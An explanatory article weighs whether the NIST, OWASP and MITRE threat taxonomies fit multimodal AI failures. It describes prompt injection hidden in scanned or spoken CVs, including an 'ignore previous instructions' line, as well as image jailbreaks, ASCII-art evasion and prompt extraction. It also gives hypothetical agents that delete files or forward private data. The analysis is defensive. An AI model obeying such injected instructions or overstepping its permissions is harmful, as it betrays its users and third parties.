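# Do security threat taxonomies fit the failures of multimodal generative models?

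## What is a threat taxonomy for, and what makes a multimodal model different?

A security threat taxonomy is a published scheme of named categories for attacks on a system. Defenders use it to plan, report incidents and compare findings. Ordinary software has had such schemes for decades, and AI systems now have several. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes Top 10 lists of the leading risks to web applications and, separately, to applications built on language models. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, catalogues software weaknesses and attackers' methods, and its ATLAS catalogue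 covers attacks on AI.

All three now have to deal with multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one modality (a kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video). A user can show such a model a photograph and ask about it aloud. Some of these models' failures resemble attacks on ordinary software, some depend on how a picture and a sentence combine, and some involve no attacker. Whether the existing categories fit depends on what people need them for and on how the models work.

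### What the categories are for

SQL injection, an old flaw in web software, illustrates the uses of a taxonomy. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each query by pasting the visitor's input into the middle of a command. MITRE's *CWE-89* is the entry for this flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 900 kinds of software weakness. It describes a site where users search their own items by name. One user types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" ends the search term early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is always true and the site returns everyone's items.

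An identifier such as CWE-89 is useful first as a name. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that much of the security information then in circulation was impossible to combine or compare, because people and organisations used their own terms. Two teams that write "CWE-89" know they are talking about the same problem.

A reviewer can also use a catalogue as a checklist, going through the entries to see which apply to a new system. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, expected an organised record of past flaws to help both designers and people assessing a system that someone else has built.

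A taxonomy also gives analysts the shared labels they need to count weaknesses. For MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), analysts took 39,080 public vulnerability records covering a year and worked out how often each weakness was the root cause. They ranked the weaknesses by multiplying that frequency by average severity, and SQL injection came second.

For a developer, the main benefit is probably that the name leads to a fix. The CWE entry recommends parameterised queries, which work against the whole class of flaw because they keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats that text as a command. In a Help Net Security interview, *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CWE project at MITRE, argued that treating each vulnerability as a separate event costs more over time than removing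 the underlying weakness.

### Attack, vulnerability, failure, incident

People use these four words loosely, which causes a lot of confusion about AI categories. The same website can illustrate all four.

The vulnerability is the line of code that pastes the visitor's text into the command, and it may go unnoticed for years. The user who enters the odd search term carries out the attack, which Howard and Longstaff define as a series of steps taken intentionally to achieve a result that the system's owner has not authorised.

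A failure is any case in which the system does something it should not, with or without an attacker. Suppose a customer called O'Reilly types her surname into the form. Her apostrophe is the same character as the attacker's quotation mark, and the query breaks unless the code handles it properly. If the programmer instead strips out apostrophes for safety, the site stores the wrong name.

An incident involves actual harm. In 2008 attackers used a single SQL injection string to compromise a large number of web servers, then altered the sites to serve malicious code. Howard and Longstaff define an incident as a group of related attacks, so O'Reilly's case does not count, however much trouble the broken form causes her. For AI systems the word is used more broadly, for any event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. Damage that a model does when nobody is attacking it is an incident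 only under this broader definition.

### How a multimodal model takes in a picture or a sound

A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens and represents each one as a vector (a long list of numbers). It predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. A multimodal model usually keeps this process and adds a front end for other kinds of input, such as images.

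Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) describe the design they consider typical in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*. A neural network called a vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors that represent its content. A projector then converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's text vectors. The model joins the image vectors $V$ and the text vectors $H$ end to end to form a single input sequence, $X = [V; H]$. Each layer of the language model processes the whole sequence, applying the same weights to image and text vectors. The model generates its output as a continuation of this sequence.

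In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an openly released model, for example, the encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the picture. The projector maps each group of four neighbouring patches into the space of text vectors, and a Qwen3 language model processes the result. Sound has its own encoder and projector. In *OmniSIFT* (2026), which concerns models that handle video with its soundtrack, the input consists of two-second chunks, each holding visual tokens followed by audio tokens, interleaved with the written instructions. Text can be a small part of the input, and *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) puts the share of non-text tokens above 80% in most reasoning tasks.

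The model does use all this material. When Wang and colleagues replaced the image vectors with random noise in 13 models, accuracy on a test of questions about pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. But four standard measures of how closely the image and text vectors resemble each other inside the model did not reliably distinguish the real picture from the noise. Those measures are therefore a poor guide to whether a picture influenced an answer, which an investigator often needs to know after a failure before choosing a category.

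Models that produce images, audio or video vary more. Some add a decoder that turns the language model's output into another modality; *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Emu2, which produces interleaved text and images. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a single network, trained from scratch on text and image tokens together, that both answers questions about pictures and generates them. Many stand-alone generators of images, video and music start from random noise and refine it in steps, guided by a written prompt. The pictures or voices these systems produce may be harmful even when nothing about the input is unusual.

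### Why nothing separates data from instructions

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), by the security writer Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, describes an earlier form of the problem. The old telephone network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier puts SQL injection and prompt injection in the same family. In prompt injection, some input makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions.

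Prompt injection resembles SQL injection only in part, and the differences matter for classification. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line reach the model as one run of text. The model only predicts the next token, so it lacks the boundary between commands and stored values that databases have by design and that parameterised queries enforce.

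Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking untrusted content with tags. David C sees these defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises limiting what the system can do once it has gone wrong. He bases his argument on how the models work rather than on an experiment, but the description of the single sequence above supports it.

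That argument also applies to images and audio. If the CV arrives as a scan, the hidden line passes through the vision encoder and the projector, and comes out as vectors in the same sequence as the recruiter's request. A spoken version would come in through the audio encoder. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists this among the main ways of attacking such systems. An attacker hides instructions in an image or a recording, and the model interprets them as commands.

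A developer can't just tell the model never to follow instructions in a picture, because users sometimes want it to. A pupil who photographs a worksheet and asks for help wants the model to act on the printed questions, but a recruiter who uploads a scanned CV does not want it to act on anything printed there. Both pictures contain imperatives, and only the context shows which ones the model should follow. Some designs keep the modalities partly apart. The network in *Beyond Language Modeling* has separate sublayers for text tokens and image tokens, but this does not separate orders from information.

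This also makes a taxonomy harder to design. The typed, scanned and spoken versions of the CV trick exploit the same property of the model, but a filter that inspects text may catch the first and miss the other two. Jain and colleagues decided against sorting attacks by modality because it would separate related ones. But putting all three versions in one category hides a difference that the person building the filter needs to know about.

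### Five tests of fit

Howard and Longstaff proposed six marks of a satisfactory taxonomy. Its categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They added that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short on some of these. A slightly different set suits schemes for AI, which their publishers revise often:

1. Coverage: is there a category for this failure?
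2. Exclusivity: is there only one?
3. Usefulness: does the label point to a defence?
4. Agreement: would two people choose the same label?
5. Stability: does the label survive new versions of the scheme?

The agreement criterion combines "unambiguous" and "repeatable" from the 1998 version, and stability replaces "accepted". Usefulness is narrower here than in that version, where it meant giving insight into the field.

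SQL injection meets the coverage criterion because CWE has had an entry for it since 2006. But a taxonomy can easily seem to cover more than it does if it has a category called "other". The 1994 taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues has several, which Howard and Longstaff took as a sign that the list might not be exhaustive. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database usually work from a simplified set of 130 weaknesses and mark anything outside it as "other", a label that nobody can act on.

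SQL injection has been harder to fit into exclusive categories. In OWASP's 2004 list, it belonged to both Unvalidated Input and Injection Flaws. Double labels distort counts. While compiling the 2025 ranking, MITRE found that one prolific publisher of vulnerability records often listed both the correct specific weakness and its broader parent, and the team had to delete the parents. Sometimes a rule for choosing one category solves the problem. In Howard and Longstaff's scheme, an attack that uses a hacker's toolkit fits two categories because the toolkit contains scripts. They tell classifiers to pick the more sophisticated category, so everyone files the attack in the same place even though the categories still overlap.

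CWE-89 is about as useful as a label can be, because it points developers to a specific fix, parameterised queries. Broader labels are less useful, since a developer who hears only "injection" still has to find out which kind. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), an assessment by a security firm, notes that half the categories in the web list now cover more than 30 CWE weaknesses each, and that OWASP presents the list primarily as an awareness document. Even when "prompt injection" is the correct label, there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to apply.

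Agreement is the test people most often take for granted. The clearest experiment on it concerns severity scores, not categories. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate widespread types of flaw, and found that they applied several of its criteria inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of these changed a severity rating. A score built from eight separate judgements can vary in more ways than a single choice from a list, so the 68% probably overstates how inconsistently people assign categories.

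Evidence on the categories themselves is less direct. For its 2025 ranking, MITRE flagged 9,468 records (24% of the total) because their labels were too abstract, commonly misused, or different from the one a keyword tool suggested. A flagged label may still be correct, since MITRE calls the keyword list imperfect and some publishers who replied confirmed their original choice. In the Help Net Security interview, Summers described a more systematic mistake, in which newcomers often label a vulnerability by its outcome instead of its cause. AI taxonomies that mix causes, methods and harms in one list make this mistake more likely.

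The two kinds of scheme differ most in stability. MITRE has renamed the SQL injection entry six times since 2006 but has kept its number, 89, so old records still point to the right place. In OWASP's web list, the category that includes SQL injection was A2 in 2007, A1 from 2010 to 2017, A03 in 2021 and A05 in 2025, so a report that cites "A1" also needs to give the list's year. Even with fixed numbers, statistics may not be comparable, because the counting rules can change. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that 219 records mapped to CWE-269, a broad weakness, in 2025. Under the previous rule, which counted narrower weaknesses as part of broader ones, it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed in the Top 25.

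## How does NIST sort attacks, and where does modality come in?

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by facts about the attacker, and the medium that carries an attack does not affect its category. For the March 2025 edition (NIST AI 100-2e2025), Vassilev and colleagues drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. They aimed to cover the attacks that researchers had studied most and that still worked, and they offer the taxonomy as a starting point rather than a complete list.

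### The five axes

NIST classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. All five apply when a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him.

The system is either predictive or generative. A predictive model assigns its input a label, such as "spam", or a number. A generative model produces content that resembles its training data. The recruiter's language model is generative, although scoring CVs is a predictive task. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that people also use generative models for such tasks.

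The main division in the life cycle is between training and deployment. During training, an attacker can tamper with the data or the model, which researchers call poisoning. After deployment, most attackers can act only through the model's inputs.

NIST takes three attacker goals from general security practice: stopping other people from using a system (availability), making it produce wrong results that suit the attacker (integrity), and obtaining restricted information (privacy). For generative systems, NIST adds misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. The candidate wants a false assessment, so his attack is an integrity violation.

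Capabilities are what an attacker can control or reach. For generative systems, these are the training data, the model's parameters, user queries, and resources the model reads, such as documents and web pages. The candidate controls a resource. Because the recruiter is the model's user and the candidate is a third party, the candidate's line is an indirect prompt injection. If the recruiter typed the same line himself, it would be a direct one.

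The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in a white-box attack, to little or none, in a black-box attack. A job candidate who can only guess what software the employer uses is close to the black-box end.

### One technique under four goals

The report includes an index that gives each kind of attack an identifier starting with "NISTAML". These are the entries for generative AI:

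| Heading | Attacks listed under it |
|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity violations (.02) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
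| Misuse violations (.04) | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) |

Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under all four goals. An injected prompt can make a model run a slow, looping task, summarise a document falsely, forward private emails, or produce forbidden text. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately list some attacks more than once because the same technique can serve different goals. But an incident record that contains only NISTAML.018 doesn't show the attacker's purpose, so a careful analyst would also record an identifier for the goal.

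NIST gives model poisoning three numbers across the predictive and generative halves of the index: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain attacks. Anyone counting cases of model poisoning has to add these up, whereas counting integrity attacks by prompt injection means separating them from other cases under a single number. The numbering can also mislead, since .013 and .018 look like subdivisions of availability (.01) wherever they appear.

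"Supply chain attacks" is an odd heading to list beside the four goals because it describes how an attack enters a system. For instance, a developer might download a poisoned model and build on it, and an attacker could use that model to pursue any of the four goals.

The index also disagrees in places with the rest of Vassilev and colleagues' report. The diagram of generative attacks shows indirect prompt injection as a route to misuse, but the index omits this route, and two identifiers for availability attacks (.016 and .017) appear only in the body text. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged an error on one of the two index pages in a note on the report's web page and promised to correct it in a later revision. These discrepancies hardly matter to someone who wants to understand prompt injection, but they matter more to someone building a database on the identifiers.

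### What NIST says about modality

Vassilev and colleagues discuss data modality in a short section of the chapter on predictive AI, where they call their taxonomy "independent of the modality of the data in specific applications". They list the kinds of data on which researchers have demonstrated attacks: images, text, audio, video, tables, and cybersecurity data such as network traffic.

NIST classifies all the following attacks as evasion, but modality affects how an attacker builds them. Pixel values vary more or less continuously, so an attacker with full access to the model can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, and then make the changes that help most. Text consists of separate words, and an altered sentence still has to keep its meaning. In audio, Carlini and Wagner made slightly altered copies of recordings that a speech recogniser would transcribe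 as any text they chose. In video, an attacker can alter a few frames or all of them.

The claim of independence applies only to the predictive taxonomy. The generative chapter has no section on modality, though NIST notes there that prompt injection and the theft of system prompts are also relevant to multimodal and text-to-image models. One of the chapter's examples depends on modality. The tool PromptStealer uses an image-captioning model and a classifier to reconstruct the prompt behind a text-to-image model's output. NIST discusses it together with attacks in which the attacker asks a chatbot to repeat its instructions, since in both cases the attacker wants a prompt that may be a commercial secret.

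Vassilev and colleagues give multimodal models their own section only in the closing chapter, on challenges for the field. They report emerging evidence that redundant information across modalities does not necessarily make a model more robust. Some studies have found that it can help, since the sound might still give the right answer if someone tampers with the picture. But unless developers make a specific effort to exploit the redundancy, an attack on one modality can succeed across a wide range of tasks even though the others are intact.

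The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered but correctly labelled inputs to the training data. This is already demanding for one modality and may become impractical as the number of possible combinations of modalities grows. A model that takes text, images, audio and video gives an attacker 15 combinations to choose from, counting each modality alone. Researchers have also devised efficient ways to perturb several modalities at once, so Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences designed for single-modality perturbations are unlikely to be robust.

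That is useful advice for a developer, but an analyst cannot record the problem using the taxonomy. If a model withstands an altered image and an altered recording separately but fails when an attacker sends both, the taxonomy has no identifier for the difference.

### Where does a perturbed image belong?

Evasion (NISTAML.022) appears in the index only under predictive AI. Vassilev and colleagues define it by its effect on classification. The attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. In a well-known example, a vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

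A chat model that accepts images answers in sentences, so an attacker may have no class label to change. Someone can still make tiny changes to a photograph so that the model describes it wrongly or agrees to a request it would otherwise refuse. This is the same method as evasion, but the generative half of the index has no entry for evasion. If a user alters the picture to obtain forbidden content, prompt injection under misuse fits fairly well. If a third party plants the picture to misinform the user, the nearest entries are indirect prompt injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027). But a picture altered only to make the model mistake a cat for a dog contains nothing most people would call a prompt. An analyst who cares about the mechanism would still want to use the evasion entry (.022).

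The predictive and generative halves of the taxonomy overlap in several places. Vassilev and colleagues say that many predictive attack types also apply to generative systems, though their examples are data poisoning, model poisoning and model extraction. In their section on direct prompting techniques, they also describe optimisation-based attacks as similar to the evasion attacks in the predictive chapter. In an optimisation-based attack, the attacker chooses a measurable target, such as a reply that begins with "Sure", and runs a search for an input that produces it. Vassilev and colleagues later add that attackers can use optimisation to craft indirect injections too.

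On this reading, an image optimised to jailbreak a chat model is a prompting attack made with evasion methods. This seems the most sensible way to read the report and resolves much of the problem, but it leaves out images that only cause the model to misdescribe them. The examples in the passage also involve text, mostly strings that an attacker adds before or after a request, so readers have to work out for themselves how the categories apply to images.

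The predictive chapter, conversely, includes a misuse of a generative system. Its evasion section gives the example of an attack on chatbots in which the user draws a forbidden word in ASCII art (a picture made of typed characters) and gets harmful information that the plain word would not have produced. When NIST announced the report, it named evasion among the attacks on generative systems, whereas the report's introduction lists poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

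So the perturbed image more or less passes the coverage test, since an analyst can defend at least three labels for it. The more likely problem is that two analysts will choose different labels.

Readers' choice of category affects which defences they read about next. Under evasion, Vassilev and colleagues discuss adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. Many of the defences under direct prompting are for text, such as paraphrasing the user's message or flagging improbable strings of words, and paraphrasing cannot be applied to a photograph. Adversarial training does appear in both sets, one prompting defence uses an idea from randomised smoothing, and measures such as monitoring users or limiting their queries work for any medium. Still, someone who looks up only NISTAML.018 could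 miss much of the research on altered images.

### The case for leaving modality out

A good argument for NIST's approach is that the typed, scanned and spoken versions of the candidate's hidden line fall in the same place on all five axes. If each medium had its own category, an analyst would have to add up the categories to count indirect prompt injections, as already happens with model poisoning.

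The number of categories would also grow quickly. The generative half of the index contains 13 distinct attacks, and splitting each by text, image, audio and video would give 52, not counting attacks that use two media at once. Each new kind of sensor might require more.

Analysts would also have something new to disagree about, because it isn't always clear what counts as one modality. Vassilev and colleagues include laser scans and infrared under images, and they concede in a footnote that cybersecurity data may combine several modalities. They make a related argument for not dividing misuse by type of harm, which is that the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same whatever the attacker wants to produce.

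These are reasons not to make modality a category, but they are much weaker reasons to leave it out of the record, because defences differ so much between modalities. NIST already describes an attack by five attributes, and modality could be a sixth, recorded alongside the category without changing it. An entry could then read "indirect prompt injection, image", or "image and audio" for the model that fails only when an attacker alters both. The index already makes a similar distinction by giving black-box evasion its own number (.025), separate from ordinary evasion, because the attacker knows less about the model.

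### Outside the taxonomy, and since 2025

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and leave conventional attacks on the computers that run a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. NIST takes a broader view of generative systems in a separate document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile is organised around risks, of which adversarial attacks are only one source, and is tied to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. A developer can use the profile to assess a failure that has no attacker, but won't find a NISTAML identifier for it.

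NIST's work on incidents also covers more than its attack taxonomy does. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary guidance, has a term for cases where an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to by the operator or an adversary.

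The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep their wording.

NIST had planned to update the taxonomy annually, and it published a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, and has a new index of attacks on them. In their abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still arrange attacks by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but they do not list modality.

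NIST has begun to build on the 2025 identifiers by writing "control overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. Organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. In an outline for predictive systems, NIST (2026) started by mapping the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls. Its sample entries link evasion to four controls: impact analysis, threat modelling, quality metrics and the reuse of threat information.

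One of the outline's two use cases is software that scans job applicants' CVs and predicts who will succeed. None of the sample controls cites prompt injection, which the taxonomy lists only under generative AI. An employer using a language model for the same screening would therefore need the generative overlay too, and NIST expects organisations to combine overlays. But when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, the generative overlay was still only a proposed use case, and the newest overlay document on the page was the January outline. For now, a team securing a chat model that reads images can find draft controls for evasion in the predictive outline, but has to plan for prompt injection without an overlay.

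## How do the OWASP lists treat images, audio and video?

OWASP's list for large language model (LLM) applications ranks only the ten risks that OWASP considers most critical, whereas NIST's taxonomy tries to describe the attacks that researchers have studied. OWASP (2026) wrote the current edition, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, for developers, architects and security teams. It has no legal force. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, notes that OWASP presents its documents as awareness and guidance rather than requirements.

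OWASP's LLM list has only ten entries, so it leaves out real risks that rank lower. The lack of an entry for a multimodal failure therefore isn't necessarily an oversight. The web list has the same limitation, and *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Parth Sane on the gap between that list's ten entries and the long tail of real vulnerabilities. OWASP discusses images and sound inside the LLM list's entries, which have room for detail. The document grew from 46 pages in 2025 to 122 in 2026, by the count in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

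### From a warning to a normal route of attack

In the 2025 edition, dated November 2024, OWASP put multimodal attacks under Prompt Injection. It warned that attackers could exploit interactions between modalities and that current techniques might struggle to detect cross-modal attacks, and it called for research into defences specific to multimodal models. In one of the entry's scenarios, an attacker hides a malicious prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. When the model processes both, the hidden prompt changes its behaviour, which may lead to unauthorised actions or a leak.

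"Cross-modal" here describes an attack that enters through a picture and affects the model's answer or actions. The image in the scenario contains the whole malicious instruction, so the model might well follow it without the accompanying text. The scenario doesn't illustrate the separate problem of failures that arise only when two acceptable inputs are combined.

OWASP widened the entry in August 2026. According to Respan, an injection can now arrive through retrieved documents, a tool's output, an image, an audio track, the model's intermediate reasoning or its stored memory. It doesn't have to be human-readable or visible on the screen. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds video to the list. Respan is only partly right to describe cross-modal attacks as an addition, because the 2025 edition already used the term. The change seems to be that OWASP now treats images and audio as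 ordinary routes for an injection.

OWASP decided against creating thin new categories because it thought they would splinter the list for no gain. It also put three other developments under existing categories, such as insecure code written by AI assistants, which went under Improper Output Handling. The security firm Mend.io agrees with this choice in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, arguing that anything the model reads is untrusted input, whatever its format.

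The choice also suits OWASP's main advice on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells developers to assume someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. A recruiter who requires a human check before the model can approve a candidate has some protection against a hidden line in a CV, whether typed, scanned or spoken.

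Containment doesn't help much with the conversion from one medium to another, though, a step that developers who handle only typed text don't have to secure. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as an open problem. Suppose the recruiter's software marks every uploaded file as untrusted, then extracts the words from a scanned CV and passes them on as plain text. If the mark is lost during extraction, the hidden line would be treated as more trustworthy only because its format changed. The survey recommends that transcripts, captions and extracted text keep a label showing where they came from.

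OWASP's definition of prompt injection (LLM01) is also very broad. It covers any input, even from a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A photograph altered to make a model mistake a cat for a dog has no obvious place in NIST's generative index, but it arguably fits LLM01 even though it contains no instruction. Taken literally, the definition might also include a blurred photograph that a user sends in good faith. Many analysts would put the blurred photograph under Misinformation, and some would put the altered one there too.

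### The ten entries

Every one of the ten entries could receive a failure that involves images, audio or video. The examples below are hypothetical.

| 2026 entry | 2025 number | A failure that could fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | A line hidden in a scanned CV tells the model to approve the candidate |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | The model reads out a card number from the background of a photograph |
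| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | An assistant that only needs to read screenshots can also delete files, and does so after misreading one |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | A developer downloads a vision encoder that someone has tampered with |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Doctored training pictures teach the model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain logo |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | An attacker submits long videos to run up the operator's bill |
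| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | The model misreads the dose on a photographed medicine label, and a carer relies on it |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 (as System Prompt Leakage) | A user gets a voice assistant to read its hidden instructions aloud |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | An image search returns another customer's private pictures |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | A chat window loads a picture from a web address that the model wrote, and the request carries private data to an attacker |

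The last example involves a picture but doesn't need a multimodal model, since the model only writes the address as text. Almost any category in the list can involve media, so an eleventh category for media would overlap with the other ten.

Unbounded Consumption is the entry where modality most clearly affects the defence. OWASP warns that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing, and Citadelo and Invicti both list multimodal requests among the factors that raise the cost per request. A limit of 100 requests an hour counts a one-line question and a long video as one request each, although the video may produce vastly more tokens. OWASP therefore recommends spending caps and cost controls that count tokens, a specific fix that works for any medium.

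OWASP's Misinformation entry does not require an attacker. It covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an AI agent. The corresponding 2023 entry, Overreliance, concerned the user's behaviour, and the 2025 edition shifted the focus to the output. The misread medicine label therefore falls under this entry, whereas NIST's attack taxonomy excludes such errors.

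The entry doesn't extend easily to media that a user deliberately fakes. Someone who asks for a fake video of a politician gets what he wanted, and the video would mislead other people rather than him. If he had to get around a safety rule, an analyst could classify the case as Prompt Injection, but if the system had no such rule, none of the ten entries fits well. The list is also meant for applications built on language models, so a stand-alone image generator may be outside its scope.

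### One event, several labels

An analyst could defend three OWASP labels for the same attack. Suppose the recruiter's assistant can also send email, and the hidden line in the scanned CV is an instruction to forward the other applicants' CVs to an outside address. The line is a prompt injection. The assistant can act on it because it has permission to send email, which it doesn't need for scoring, and that is excessive agency. The result is a disclosure of sensitive information.

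OWASP acknowledges this kind of overlap in a diagram, which Eric (2026) describes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* after checking the official document. The diagram arranges the ten risks in three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. All four have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. For instance, a malicious tool can make Excessive Agency the starting point of an attack.

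The diagram helps with planning defences, because a planner can start from the impact that would harm the organisation most and work outwards. Anyone using it to count events needs a rule for choosing among the rings, or must allow several labels per event. Otherwise one team will file the CV case under LLM01 and another under LLM02.

The entry numbers change between editions. Only the top two entries kept their 2025 positions in the 2026 list, and Respan warns that a finding labelled LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 but means Unbounded Consumption now. Prompt Injection has been LLM01 in all three editions, so a hidden instruction in an image has a more stable label than most failures. But the entry has grown, and counts of LLM01 from different years may not cover the same events. Finding the current edition also took some care at first, because OWASP's main page for the list still presented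 the 2025 edition as the newest when Eric checked on 12 August 2026, even though the 2026 document was elsewhere on the site.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

OWASP based earlier rankings entirely on a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and, according to Respan, a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were left without a category. The vote counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the records for about 25%. OWASP gave the records less weight so that one year of imperfect data could not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

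OWASP calls the records incidents, but vulnerability databases list weaknesses, some of which may never have harmed anyone. The count therefore probably mixes actual and potential damage.

The vote and the records were consistent on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second. Both also showed Excessive Agency becoming more serious, and it rose from sixth to third. They differed most on Misinformation, which was near the bottom in the practitioners' vote and near the top in the records, and which rose from ninth to seventh in the list. Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, but a count of records only measures how often failures were reported, so it can't support a claim about their cost.

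Prompt injection had the opposite result. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would have missed the top ten on the number of records alone. The published weights don't fully explain why it stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Sensitive Information Disclosure would have scored 2 if it came second in both rankings, and taken first place. So OWASP must have combined the evidence in some other way, perhaps with scores that let a wide lead in the vote outweigh a low number of records.

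### Do defences explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", writing that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, because developers have known about prompt injection for longer than most risks specific to language models. Even when they can't prevent an injection, they can remove the model's access to email or require a human to approve payments, so the injection may do nothing worth reporting.

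Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working, which is hard to reconcile with other assessments. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. Citadelo says that no reliable prevention exists. If so, most of the defences' effect would have to come from limiting the damage.

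Another possibility is that injections happen but are rarely recorded as injections. Prompt injection is a method, but people often label an event by its result, a mistake that Alec Summers of MITRE has seen among newcomers to CWE. In the recruiter's case, a reporter who sees only that private CVs have leaked will probably record a disclosure. Vulnerability databases are also designed for flaws in particular products, whereas language models in general are susceptible to injection. An investigator who no longer has the image or recording may also be unable to tell an injection from an ordinary error.

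Prompt injection might have made the top ten if the 1,075 records that lacked enough detail had been classified. If each classified record went into one category, a risk in eleventh place or lower had at most 603 of the 6,639, far fewer than the number left unclassified. Injections may be especially common among the unclassified records, because identifying one usually requires the input that caused it, but there is no direct evidence that they are.

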